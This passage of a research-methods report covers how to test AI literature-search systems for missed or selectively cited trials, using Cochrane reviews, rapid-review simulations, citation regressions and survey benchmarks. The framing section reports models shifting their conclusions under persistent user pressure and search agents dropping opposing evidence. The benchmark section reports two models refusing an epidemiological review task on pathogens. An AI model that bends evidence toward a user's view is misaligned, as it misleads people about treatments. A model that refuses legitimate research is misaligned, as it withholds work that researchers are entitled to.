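| Direction of effect | Share of trials that favour the treatment | Other papers cite favourable trials more often |
| Significance | Share whose confidence interval excludes no effect | Large trials reach significance more easily |
| Sample size | Number of participants analysed | Large trials are more prominent and often more reliable |
| Funding | Share that a manufacturer paid for | Manufacturers may run larger trials |
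| Harms | Share that report side effects, and what they found | Data on harms may be in less visible follow-up papers |

The tester should choose one main comparison in advance. With five features and several outcomes per review, some differences will look significant by chance.

In the ten-trial example, the system cited 83% of the favourable trials and 25% of the null ones, a gap of 58 percentage points. The tester can calculate this gap for each review and average the gaps. This compares trials only within the same review, which matters because some treatments work better than others and some topics are easier to search. A review in which every trial found a benefit can't be included in the average because it has no null trials.

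Suppose 20 reviews all resemble the invented one, and the system cites six trials from each. If it chose them at random, it would cite 72 favourable trials on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If it cited 84, an average of 0.6 more per review, the excess would be more than three standard deviations and very unlikely to be due to chance.

That calculation assumes the system picks each trial separately, but it may find or miss trials with similar results together. If this doubled the standard deviation, the same excess would be only 1.7 standard deviations, which could easily happen by chance. The tester should therefore estimate the uncertainty from how much the gap varies between reviews, as with recall.

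### Recomputing the result from the cited trials

The tester can repeat the reviewers' meta-analysis using only the trials the AI summary cites to see how much the omissions matter, which a gap in citation rates doesn't show. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (Kusa, Knoth and colleagues, 2023) proposes scoring automated search and screening systems in this way.

The paper uses five invented studies, with a pooled risk ratio of 2.65, to show that systems with the same recall can reach different answers. A system that finds only one of the five has a recall of 20%, whichever study it finds. If it finds only the largest, which carries 63% of the weight, the risk ratio is 2.63, almost the same as the pooled result. If it finds only a particular small study, the risk ratio is 0.52, which reverses the direction of the effect.

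The choice of score also mattered when Kusa and colleagues compared existing screening systems. They ranked the systems by how closely each system's recomputed results matched the reviewers' results, and again by a standard measure of ranking quality. Every system except the best changed position between the two rankings.

A tester can combine reviews by dividing each review's odds ratio from the cited trials by its odds ratio from all the trials, then averaging the results. In the ten-trial example the division gives 0.91, so the cited trials make the drug look better than all ten trials do. The average shows whether a system's omissions tend to favour treatments, but it can be close to 1 even if most answers are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The tester should therefore also report the average size of the error regardless of direction, and count separately the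 outcomes for which the cited trials have no data.

To distinguish selection from chance, a computer can draw thousands of random sets of trials from each review, each the same size as the set the system cited, and recompute the result for each set. If the cited trials give a more favourable result than nearly all the random sets across many reviews, chance is a poor explanation.

The recomputed figure is based on the trials the answer cites, so it doesn't show whether the answer omits or misreports any of their outcomes. A result that differs from the review's isn't necessarily worse, because an answer that omits small, badly run trials could be closer to the truth.

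### How often missing studies change a conclusion

Researchers have studied the effect of missing trials for years because reviewers sometimes need to take shortcuts. A rapid review is a faster systematic review that might search only one database or ignore older papers. These shortcuts leave out trials regardless of their results, so research on them gives a rough idea of what to expect from an AI system that doesn't select trials by result.

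Kusa and colleagues removed papers at random from 32 Cochrane reviews and recalculated 824 outcomes. When they removed one paper from each review, average recall was 92% and fewer than 5% of the outcomes changed. When they removed five, recall fell to 63% and 24% of the outcomes changed. About two-fifths of the changed outcomes could not be recalculated because no studies with data remained. Half of the original outcomes relied on only one or two studies, so removing a few papers could leave them with no data.

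Missing trials can change a review's numbers without changing its conclusion. In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) picked 60 Cochrane reviews at random and repeated each one's search in 14 shortened versions, using one to three databases with or without checking reference lists. They then asked Cochrane authors whether their conclusions would have been different. Searching only Embase would have changed the conclusions of 27% of the reviews (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Even searching three databases and checking reference lists would have changed the conclusions of 8% (3% to 18%).

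Most of these changes made a conclusion less certain. The conclusion reversed in only 2% of reviews (0% to 9%) when the researchers combined one database with another or with reference lists. A human reviewer who found fewer trials would report the loss of certainty, but an AI system may not, because it has no way to determine how many trials it missed.

The same team recalculated the effect estimates in 47 of the 60 reviews (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020, *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates*). Depending on the search, 34% to 79% of the recalculated estimates were identical to the originals. Another 6% to 13% either pointed in the opposite direction or couldn't be calculated, though none of the reversed estimates was statistically significant. The median ratio of odds ratios was 1.00, so the errors didn't consistently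 make treatments look better or worse.

Recall can badly understate how much evidence a search misses, as one of the 47 meta-analyses shows. It pooled five trials on stopping treatment because of side effects. No shortened search could find two of them, because they were unpublished data from the manufacturer. Recall therefore could not exceed 60%, but the two missing trials carried 82.5% of the weight. With one shortened search, the odds ratio was off by a factor of 2.39. Ewald and colleagues expect shortened searches to cause more trouble for side effects than for main outcomes, but only three of their 47 outcomes concerned withdrawals due to side effects.

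Even the weakest of these searches found at least 86% of the trials in more than half of the meta-analyses, whereas the chatbots in Liu and colleagues' test cited an average of 39%. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) simulated much heavier losses. It took the main yes-or-no outcome from each of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, which included 16,088 studies, and repeated the meta-analysis without the studies that each shortcut would have missed.

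| Studies used | Share of studies kept | Odds ratio changed by under 5% | Odds ratio changed by 20% or more | No usable data left | Lost significance | Gained significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In PubMed | 88.6% | 81.0% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| At least 50 participants | 77.3% | 68.4% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| At least 100 participants | 52.3% | 45.9% | 14.7% | 25.2% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
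| From the last 10 years | 46.2% | 38.9% | 17.9% | 29.8% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| At least 200 participants | 30.4% | 28.4% | 13.6% | 45.1% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Largest trial only | 15.6% | 34.0% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 13.7% | 3.0% |

Using only the largest trial kept half as many studies as the 200-participant rule, but it almost always left a usable result. It agreed with the full meta-analysis on statistical significance in 81% of cases, compared with 49% for the 200-participant rule. However, the largest trial often gave a quite different estimate of the effect size. Neither shortcut is better for every purpose, and readers can't tell how they differ in these respects from recall alone.

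The simulations that drop trials with fewer than 100 or 200 participants are the closest to Liu and colleagues' chatbots, which also tended to miss small trials and whose average recall fell between those of the two simulations. In these simulations, a fifth to a quarter of the odds ratios changed by 20% or more among meta-analyses that still had data. This is only a loose guide to chatbots, because they don't apply a strict size limit. They may also omit trials for reasons connected with the results, whereas a size limit is only indirectly related to the results.

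With every shortcut that Marshall and colleagues tested, results lost statistical significance at least three times as often as they gained it. One would expect this pattern when data go missing regardless of the findings. If an AI system's omissions caused as many gains as losses, one could reasonably suspect that it was selecting trials by their results, though its preference for large trials could affect the comparison.

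Some of the changes may have been improvements. Among studies with fewer than 100 participants, 67% had a high or unclear risk of bias because researchers might have known which treatment the next patient would receive, compared with 49% of larger studies. Marshall and colleagues also cite earlier research in which trials with fewer than 50 participants exaggerated benefits by almost 50% compared with trials of 1,000 or more.

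Smaller studies of rapid reviews suggest that whether missing studies change the conclusions depends on the topic. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* tested a method that missed between 0% and 67% of the relevant studies. On cancer topics, the Cochrane authors would have reached the same conclusions, sometimes with less certainty. On a public health topic, two of three rapid reviews found too little evidence to draw any conclusion. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* describes two earlier studies of screening by one person instead of two. One found no changes to the conclusions, while the other found substantial changes in 3 of 6 screenings.

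### Whether AI systems prefer favourable trials

No published study appears to have tested whether AI systems omit trials with null or unfavourable results more often than other trials. Liu and colleagues compared cited and missed studies by size, age, citation rate and open access, but not by direction of effect, significance, funding or harms. Researchers could run most of this test with existing data, because Liu and colleagues have published the chatbots' answers and their analysis code, and the reviews contain the trial results.

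AI searches may favor positive results for two reasons. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that a search worded around a hypothesis will match abstracts that support it better than reports of null results, which may use different language. It also cites Duyx and colleagues, who warn that negative findings are less likely to appear in titles, abstracts and keywords, so standard searches can miss them. An AI system that relied on abstracts would then miss them too.

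Chauhan estimates that AI systems that do scientific research amplify the existing bias towards positive results by a factor of 2.18, the product of assumed factors of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation. Chauhan describes these as first-order estimates and doesn't claim to have measured them in a working system. The model also requires each factor to be at least 1, so it can't represent a system that corrects the bias. The argument is a good reason to run the test, but it can't replace the test's results.

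The preference for large trials could have the opposite effect, because if small trials exaggerate benefits, leaving them out should make treatments look slightly less effective. In Marshall and colleagues' simulation, dropping trials with fewer than 200 participants moved the odds ratio towards the control group by an average of 4.4% (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 7.9%) in reviews with an inactive control, such as a placebo. Most of the other shortcuts did not clearly shift results in either direction. It is therefore hard to predict whether a typical chatbot answer is too favourable or not favourable enough.

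### Separating results from prominence

If a test did find that AI systems omit null trials more often, the cause might still be that those trials are less prominent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references from ten models, found that 77% to 92% of their real citations were to open-access papers, compared with roughly 50% to 55% of published papers overall. For two GPT-5 models, the median cited paper had received more than 1,000 citations. A system that selected only famous papers would tend to cite favourable trials because, as Sterne and colleagues point out, significant results attract more citations.

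Logistic regression can help to separate the two. The tester models the log odds that the system cites a trial:

- log odds of citation = *a* + *b* × favourable result + *c* × log sample size + *d* × log citations per year

Here *a* has a separate value for each review, and "favourable result" is 1 for a favourable trial and 0 otherwise. If *b* is 0.4, the odds of citation are about 50% higher for a favourable trial than for a null trial of the same size and citation rate in the same review. Liu and colleagues' regression already includes size and citations, so the main change would be to add the trial's result. But with only 20 reviews, the interval for *b* would probably be wide.

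If favourable trials get more citations and a chatbot picks the most-cited papers, the adjusted *b* could be zero even though the chatbot's readers still get an overly favourable view of the drug. The unadjusted gap and the recomputed estimate describe the effect on those readers. The adjusted figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

An ordinary search engine that ranks papers by citations could produce the same pattern without processing the results, so neither figure shows that a system intends to mislead anyone. To find out whether results affect the choice, an experimenter could give a system two versions of the same abstract, one reporting a benefit and the other no effect, and see which it cites more often. A clear difference would show that the system responds to the results but would not establish intent, because the system might treat a null finding as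 less relevant to a question about whether a drug works.

### Questions that lean one way

People often word questions about a treatment to suggest the answer they expect. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether this wording changes what language models conclude from the same evidence. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstracts of trials from Cochrane reviews. The models answered paired questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and another model judged each answer's conclusion about the direction of the evidence.

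Two answers to the same positively worded question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was worded positively and the other negatively. This difference of about 4 percentage points is statistically clear but much smaller than the 24% disagreement between answers to identical questions. When the user kept pressing the same view over four turns, agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%.

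The wording of the questions hardly affected which trials the models cited. The overlap in citations between paired answers was at most 0.04 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the questions leaned in opposite directions. So in this test the models mostly changed how they interpreted the evidence, not which trials they cited. But they had an average of only about five trials per review to choose from, all supplied in advance. The comparison also measures only whether the answers agree, so it doesn't show that they moved towards the user's view.

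A system that runs its own searches has many more chances to select evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) presents a method for auditing this selection in research agents and applies it to 216 runs, arranged in 108 pairs. It estimates which side of a claim the wider pool of documents supports, then examines how the agent's choice of documents and its decision to stop searching affect the evidence it opens. An agent's early findings can influence its later searches, and the finished report can't show when the evidence became one-sided. A tester would need the agent's logs to find out, as with leakage.

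*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests framing more directly, but uses invented evidence. Agents received a hypothesis that favoured one side, then searched collections containing balanced sets of documents supporting a correct answer and a wrong one. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to leave out the opposing evidence when selecting what to retrieve, while Qwen3-Next tended to leave it out when choosing which documents to open. Three other models opened the opposing documents but still went wrong afterwards.

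The two sets of documents used different vocabulary and the search tool matched words, so an agent that repeated the user's wording would have found more documents on the user's side, whether or not it preferred them. This effect may be weaker in medical searches, because reports on trials of the same drug tend to use similar terms whatever the results. The researchers also told agents to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis, or to open at least one source for each possible answer. Opening more opposing evidence didn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

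The same experiment would be possible with Cochrane reviews. A tester could ask a chatbot with web search whether a drug works, once in hopeful and once in sceptical wording, then compare the share of favourable trials it cites each time. Both prompts would have to use the same medical terms, so that any difference came from the user's apparent opinion and not from the search words.

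## What these benchmarks can say about open-ended questions

Recall can only be measured against a finished review, and most questions don't have one. Some are narrow medical questions that nobody has reviewed yet. Others are so broad that no list of studies could answer them.

### What the method needs

A tester can measure recall against a review only under four conditions:

- The question is narrow enough for two people to agree on whether a study addresses it.
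- Explicit eligibility criteria settle the doubtful cases.
- The evidence comes in units that the tester can count, such as trials.
- Somebody has finished the review, so the list exists.

Thomas demonstrates search tools with the question of whether mindfulness helps adults stop smoking. This question meets at least the first condition because it specifies the people, the treatment and the outcome. Many questions that people ask AI systems don't specify these.

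| Condition | Does this drug lower blood pressure? | Should this city lower its speed limit? | Why have birth rates fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Explicit criteria | Yes, such as randomized trials in adults with high blood pressure | Possible for the effect on injuries, but not for the decision | Possible only for single causes |
| Countable evidence | Trials | Studies of injuries, but also budgets, crash records and residents' opinions | Studies from many fields, plus theories and historical accounts |
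| Finished review | Often | Perhaps, for the effect on injuries | Perhaps, for a narrow part such as payments to parents |

The blood pressure question has a reference set, but a slightly different question may not. For example, a patient with kidney disease might ask whether the drug is right for her. The trials in the review may have excluded people like her, and the answer may depend on studies that the reviewers had no reason to include.

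For the first part of the speed limit question, reviewers could build a reference set by listing every study of what happened to injuries when cities lowered their limits. But the council also needs to know what new signs would cost, whether the police would enforce the limit, and how much delay residents would accept for fewer injuries. No rule determines which documents count as evidence on these points, and the last is partly a matter of values, which finding more studies would not settle.

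The birth rate question hardly has a reference set. Housing costs, contraception, education and later marriage are all possible causes, and there is no agreed end to the list. A study of rents could be relevant even if it never mentions births. Two experts could each write a good answer and cite almost none of the same work.

### Google Scholar's perfect score

Librarians have argued about how much a test on known studies can show. Gehanno, Rollin and Darmoni (2013), in *Is the coverage of google scholar enough to be used alone*, took 738 studies from 29 systematic reviews, 14 from Cochrane and 15 from the journal *JAMA*. They searched Google Scholar for each study's title and found all 738. They concluded that reviewers could use Google Scholar alone, although they wanted better search features to improve its precision.

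Giustini and Kamel Boulos (2013), in *Google Scholar is not enough to be used alone for systematic reviews*, replied that looking up a paper by its title is much easier than discovering it. They repeated the title search with 506 publications from a review of social media in health and found 476. When they entered the review's search terms instead, Google Scholar returned more than 750,000 results.

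Gehanno and colleagues measured coverage, meaning whether the studies were in the index at all. They also warn about the next step, finding those studies with a topic search. In a quick check, one such search, on two anaemia drugs for people with cancer, returned 36,630 results for 36 included studies.

Boeker, Vach and Motschall (2013), in *Google Scholar as replacement for systematic literature searches*, searched by topic for the references included in the same 14 Cochrane reviews. Their searches retrieved 92.9% of these references, but each search returned between 4,320 and 67,800 results, and Google Scholar displays only the first 1,000. To check whether a study was among the rest, Boeker and colleagues added its author's name to the search, which a reviewer could do only for a study they already knew about.

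Two later tests counted what a searcher could actually see. Bramer, Giustini and colleagues (2013), in *The comparative recall of Google Scholar versus PubMed in identical searches*, reran the searches from 21 published reviews. Bramer, Giustini and Kramer (2016), in *Comparing the coverage, recall, and precision of searches for 120 systematic reviews*, saved the results of new searches before the reviewers chose their studies, then waited for the reviews to finish.

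| Test | What the searchers entered | Share of the reviews' references found |
|---|---|---|
| Gehanno and colleagues | The title of each study | 100% (738 of 738) |
| Giustini and Kamel Boulos | The title of each publication | 94% (476 of 506) |
| Boeker and colleagues | The topic, counting all results | 93% (368 of 396) |
| Bramer and colleagues (2013) | The topic, first 1,000 results | 72% (389 of 541) |
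| Bramer and colleagues (2016) | The topic, first 1,000 results | 46% (2,224 of 4,795) |

The fall from 72% to 46% may be partly due to the choice of reviews. All 21 reviews in the earlier test had used Google Scholar, so some of their studies were probably included because Google Scholar had ranked them highly. Bramer and colleagues instead attribute the low figure in 2016 to the searches, which a librarian had designed for medical databases and which translated poorly to Google Scholar.

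The 100% therefore measures coverage, not recall. In the 2016 test, 97.2% of the references were in Google Scholar's index, but fewer than half appeared where a searcher could see them. Lau and Golder found a similar gap between what Elicit's index contained and what its search returned. A tester who asks a chatbot about a named trial is also measuring coverage.

### The argument from known to unknown evidence

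Anyone who uses a recall figure to predict how a system will do on a question without a review relies on an argument like this:

1. On questions with a finished review, the system finds a certain share of the listed studies.
2. The list is close to complete.
3. Evidence on other questions is about as easy to find.
4. The system searches in the same way whether or not a review exists.
5. Its developers haven't tuned it to this kind of test.
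6. So on other questions, it will find about the same share of the evidence.

A good benchmark can measure the share of listed studies that a system finds, and pooling and independent judging can show roughly how complete the list is. The remaining premises are about questions that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Cochrane reviews draw mainly on randomized trials, which are unusually easy to search for. Many have registration numbers, and their abstracts tend to name the treatment, the comparison and the outcome in standard terms. A study of how drivers respond to road signs may have none of these features. Elicit's search likewise found a larger share of the papers in Lau and Golder's two Cochrane reviews than of those in the other two reviews.

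Google Scholar's results also varied with the topic. In the 2016 test, nine of the 120 reviews had all their database-identified references in the first 1,000 results, while 15 had fewer than a quarter. Bramer and colleagues noticed that the exceptionally good results were often for well-defined topics, such as cashew nut allergy or injections for tennis elbow. Broad topics, such as sexual risk behaviour, were among those that did badly. This is the pattern one would expect, but it is suggestive at best because they picked the examples after seeing the results.

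A change of subject can cause a system to fail completely. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* tried to include Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its test on dangerous pathogens, but both models refused the task. A benchmark on blood pressure drugs would not have predicted those refusals. Among the five models tested, the best at screening abstracts was not the best at extracting data on outbreaks.

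Scores fell when Jung and colleagues blocked the completed reviews, so at least some systems do better when they can access the answer. Blocking a review still leaves the web different from how it would be if nobody had written one, because guidelines and later papers may cite the same trials together. An agent that finds one of these documents can get the trials from its citations instead of searching for each one.

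Google Scholar, for example, lists some papers only because another document cites them. Bramer and colleagues found 49 included references that only the finished review cited, so they did not count these as covered. In 2013, Gehanno and colleagues had counted such citation-only entries and run their searches after the reviews were published, so some of their 738 studies may have been in the index only because the reviews cited them.

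The effect could also go the other way. An agent that finds a good review may stop there and cite few trials, whereas without a review it would have to look for the trials itself. The direction probably depends on the system and on whether the user asked for primary studies.

**Tuning.** Cochrane reviews are a convenient standard for both developers and independent testers, and Elicit already advertises its recall on them. A company that tries ten versions of its search and keeps the one with the best recall on Cochrane reviews will favour changes that help to find trials, even if nobody cheats. Adding new reviews every month, as Jung and colleagues do, prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent this kind of tuning because the new questions have the same form as the old ones.

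Outsiders can't easily tell how much tuning has taken place. They could compare several versions of a system to see whether recall improves as much on education or ecology reviews as on Cochrane reviews. If only recall on Cochrane reviews rose, it would be a poor guide to recall in other subjects.

These problems are hard to avoid because, as Adam points out, evaluators can test automated searching only once a list of included studies exists. Saving a system's results before the reviewers finish, as Bramer and colleagues did, removes the risk of copying, but the test still covers only questions that somebody thought worth reviewing and completed a review of. Of the 520 searches they saved, 120 had led to a completed set of included studies by August 2015.

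The argument works best for a narrow medical question that nobody has reviewed. Recall from a test with the review blocked is then a reasonable first estimate of the share of the evidence an AI would find, though probably slightly high. For the speed limit question, the argument applies only to the studies of injuries. For the birth rate question, "the same share of the evidence" has no clear meaning because nobody can say what all the evidence would include.

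### Why a poor score says more than a good one

Most of the differences between reviewed and unreviewed questions make the reviewed ones easier. A system that misses most of the trials on a drug, even with standard terms and a good index, is unlikely to do better on the causes of a social trend. Finding nearly all the trials doesn't show that a system would do well on the social trend, because it might be good only at finding trials.

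Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this asymmetry. Suppose a third of systems search well on every kind of question, a third search well only on well-indexed medical topics, and a third search badly everywhere. A system in either of the first two groups has a 90% chance of scoring well on a Cochrane benchmark, and a system in the last group has a 10% chance.

| Result on the benchmark | Chance that the system searches well on every kind of question |
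|---|---|
| Before the test | 33% |
| Good score | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 47% |
| Poor score | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 9% |

An AI system that searches well in every field and one that searches well only in medicine would both do well on the benchmark, so a good score leaves the two possibilities about equally likely. A poor score nearly rules out the system that searches well in every field.

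This reasoning holds only if poor searching caused the low score. Recall also falls when the answer is short or the prompt is broader than the review's criteria, and an open question has no such criteria to miss. Reviewed questions can also be harder in some respects, since many trials are behind paywalls, while a city's crash records and budget may be free to read. A tester should rule out these explanations before treating low recall as a warning about other subjects.

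### Substitutes for a finished review

Researchers have developed other ways to test answers to broad questions. Each can reveal some omissions and is blind to others.

| Substitute | Omissions it can detect | Omissions it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reference list of a survey article | Papers that the survey's authors cited | Papers they left out, and whether a missing paper matters |
| Expert rubric | Points that the experts expected | Points they didn't think of, and missing studies behind a point that the answer does make |
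| Relevance judgements pooled over systems | Documents that at least one other system found | Documents that every system missed |
| A few known relevant items | The loss of those items | Nearly everything else |

A survey article describes the research on a broad subject, usually without the eligibility criteria of a systematic review. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 678 peer-reviewed surveys and used 100 of them as the standard. A language model read each survey and wrote a request to which that survey would be the ideal answer. Each request included a cut-off date and an instruction not to cite the survey itself.

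In July 2025, OpenAI's research agent found 3.3% of the surveys' references and Google's found 3.6%. These figures are low partly because the agents cited far fewer papers than the surveys did. The surveys had an average of 153 references, while Google's agent cited about 32 per report and OpenAI's about 10, so OpenAI's agent couldn't have found more than about 7%. Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary signal, partly because many of a survey's references support the same point. They also found that 79% of the cited statements in OpenAI's reports matched their sources.

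*TaxoBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, used a more selective standard, counting only the papers in a survey's taxonomy (its diagram of the field), or 53 per survey. OpenAI's o3 agent found 20.9% of these, about 11 papers per survey, and the weakest agent, Doubao, found only 3.2%. An o3-based agent from OpenAI therefore scored about six times as high in *TaxoBench* as in *ReportBench*. The topics differed too, but the shorter reference lists and the agent's longer answers probably explain much of the gap. Neither score measures how much of the relevant literature the agent found.

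Even *TaxoBench* leaves out the most open-ended subjects, because Zhang and colleagues dropped surveys too broad for a coherent taxonomy. They also asked two people to sort the papers from ten of the remaining surveys into categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two people agreed with each other at 0.23, while the AI models agreed with the survey authors at 0.36. On a second measure, which also compares the names and levels of the categories, the people scored higher. So experts can organise the same papers quite differently, and would presumably also differ over which papers to include.

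**Expert rubrics.** A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or do. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 expert-written research tasks in 22 fields and grades reports on criteria adapted to each task. For the speed limit, a rubric might require the answer to discuss injuries, enforcement, cost and traffic that moves to other streets. Rubrics suit policy questions better than recall does because they don't require an existing review.

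The weakness of a rubric is that one study can be enough to satisfy an item. An answer that cites only the most favourable study of injuries still gets credit for discussing injuries. Du and colleagues report that their grades align well with human judgement, but people reading a fluent report also struggle to notice what it leaves out. Dou and colleagues found with their legal checklist that a rubric can't cover everything.

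A tester can make a rubric stricter by also checking a report's sources. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for research agents, describes one called *RigorousBench* that combines expert rubrics with a check of whether a report's citations match a list of trustworthy sources.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, has long dealt with collections too large for anyone to read in full. Several teams run their search systems on the same questions, and assessors judge the documents that each system ranked highest, a method called pooling. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), which covers searching across languages, pooled at least the top 20 documents from every run. Pooling the extra studies for one review works the same way, except that TREC starts without a list of relevant documents.

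Assessors can also judge relevance without formal eligibility criteria. For one task in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), they imagined writing the background section of a paper and decided from each abstract whether they would read the abstract's full paper to cite it. That instruction would work for a question about birth rates, although two assessors might well disagree.

As a rule of thumb, TREC researchers decide whether a pool is complete enough to reuse by looking at the share of judged documents that are relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) sets the limit at 0.4. If assessors read 300 documents and 200 are relevant, the share is 0.67, and there are probably many more relevant documents that no system ranked highly enough to be judged. If only 60 are relevant, the share is 0.2, and there seem to be few left to find. In 2022, assessors made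 24,004 judgements on passages of text, and no question exceeded the limit.

The birth rate question would probably exceed it, since thousands of documents are relevant. The tester would then at least know not to calculate recall from the pool. Larger collections make the problem worse. When TREC's passage collection grew more than fifteenfold, the number of relevant passages grew too, according to *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025). The open web is far larger and changes every day. A low share doesn't guarantee that the pool is complete either, because systems that search in the same way can all find the same documents and miss the rest.

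The easiest check is to think of a few relevant studies, called known items, and see whether the answer includes them. Anyone who knows a little about the subject can do this for any question, and reviewers do it too.

Passing this check means little if the studies are famous. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of finding each of the five best-known studies on a subject. It will find all five 77% of the time, even if it misses most other studies on the subject. But it will miss three or more of the five only about 0.1% of the time, so a system that misses that many almost certainly has a lower chance of finding each one. (Both figures assume the system finds or misses each study independently.) The check is harder to pass if the user picks studies that are easy to overlook, such as a small study with a null result or a report from a local authority.

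A user can also inspect the search itself. Adam argues that the searches behind a review should be comprehensive, or at least unbiased, and that people should be able to evaluate and reproduce them. If an agent's log shows that it never searched for contraception, a user can see the gap in its account of falling birth rates without a reference list. Commercial agents often don't provide such a log.

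For the speed limit question, a tester could combine three of these methods. If a review of the injury studies exists, the tester could measure recall against it. A rubric written with traffic engineers and residents would cover the rest of the decision, and a few local documents would serve as known items. The tester should report the three results separately, because an average would not show which part of the evidence the answer left out.
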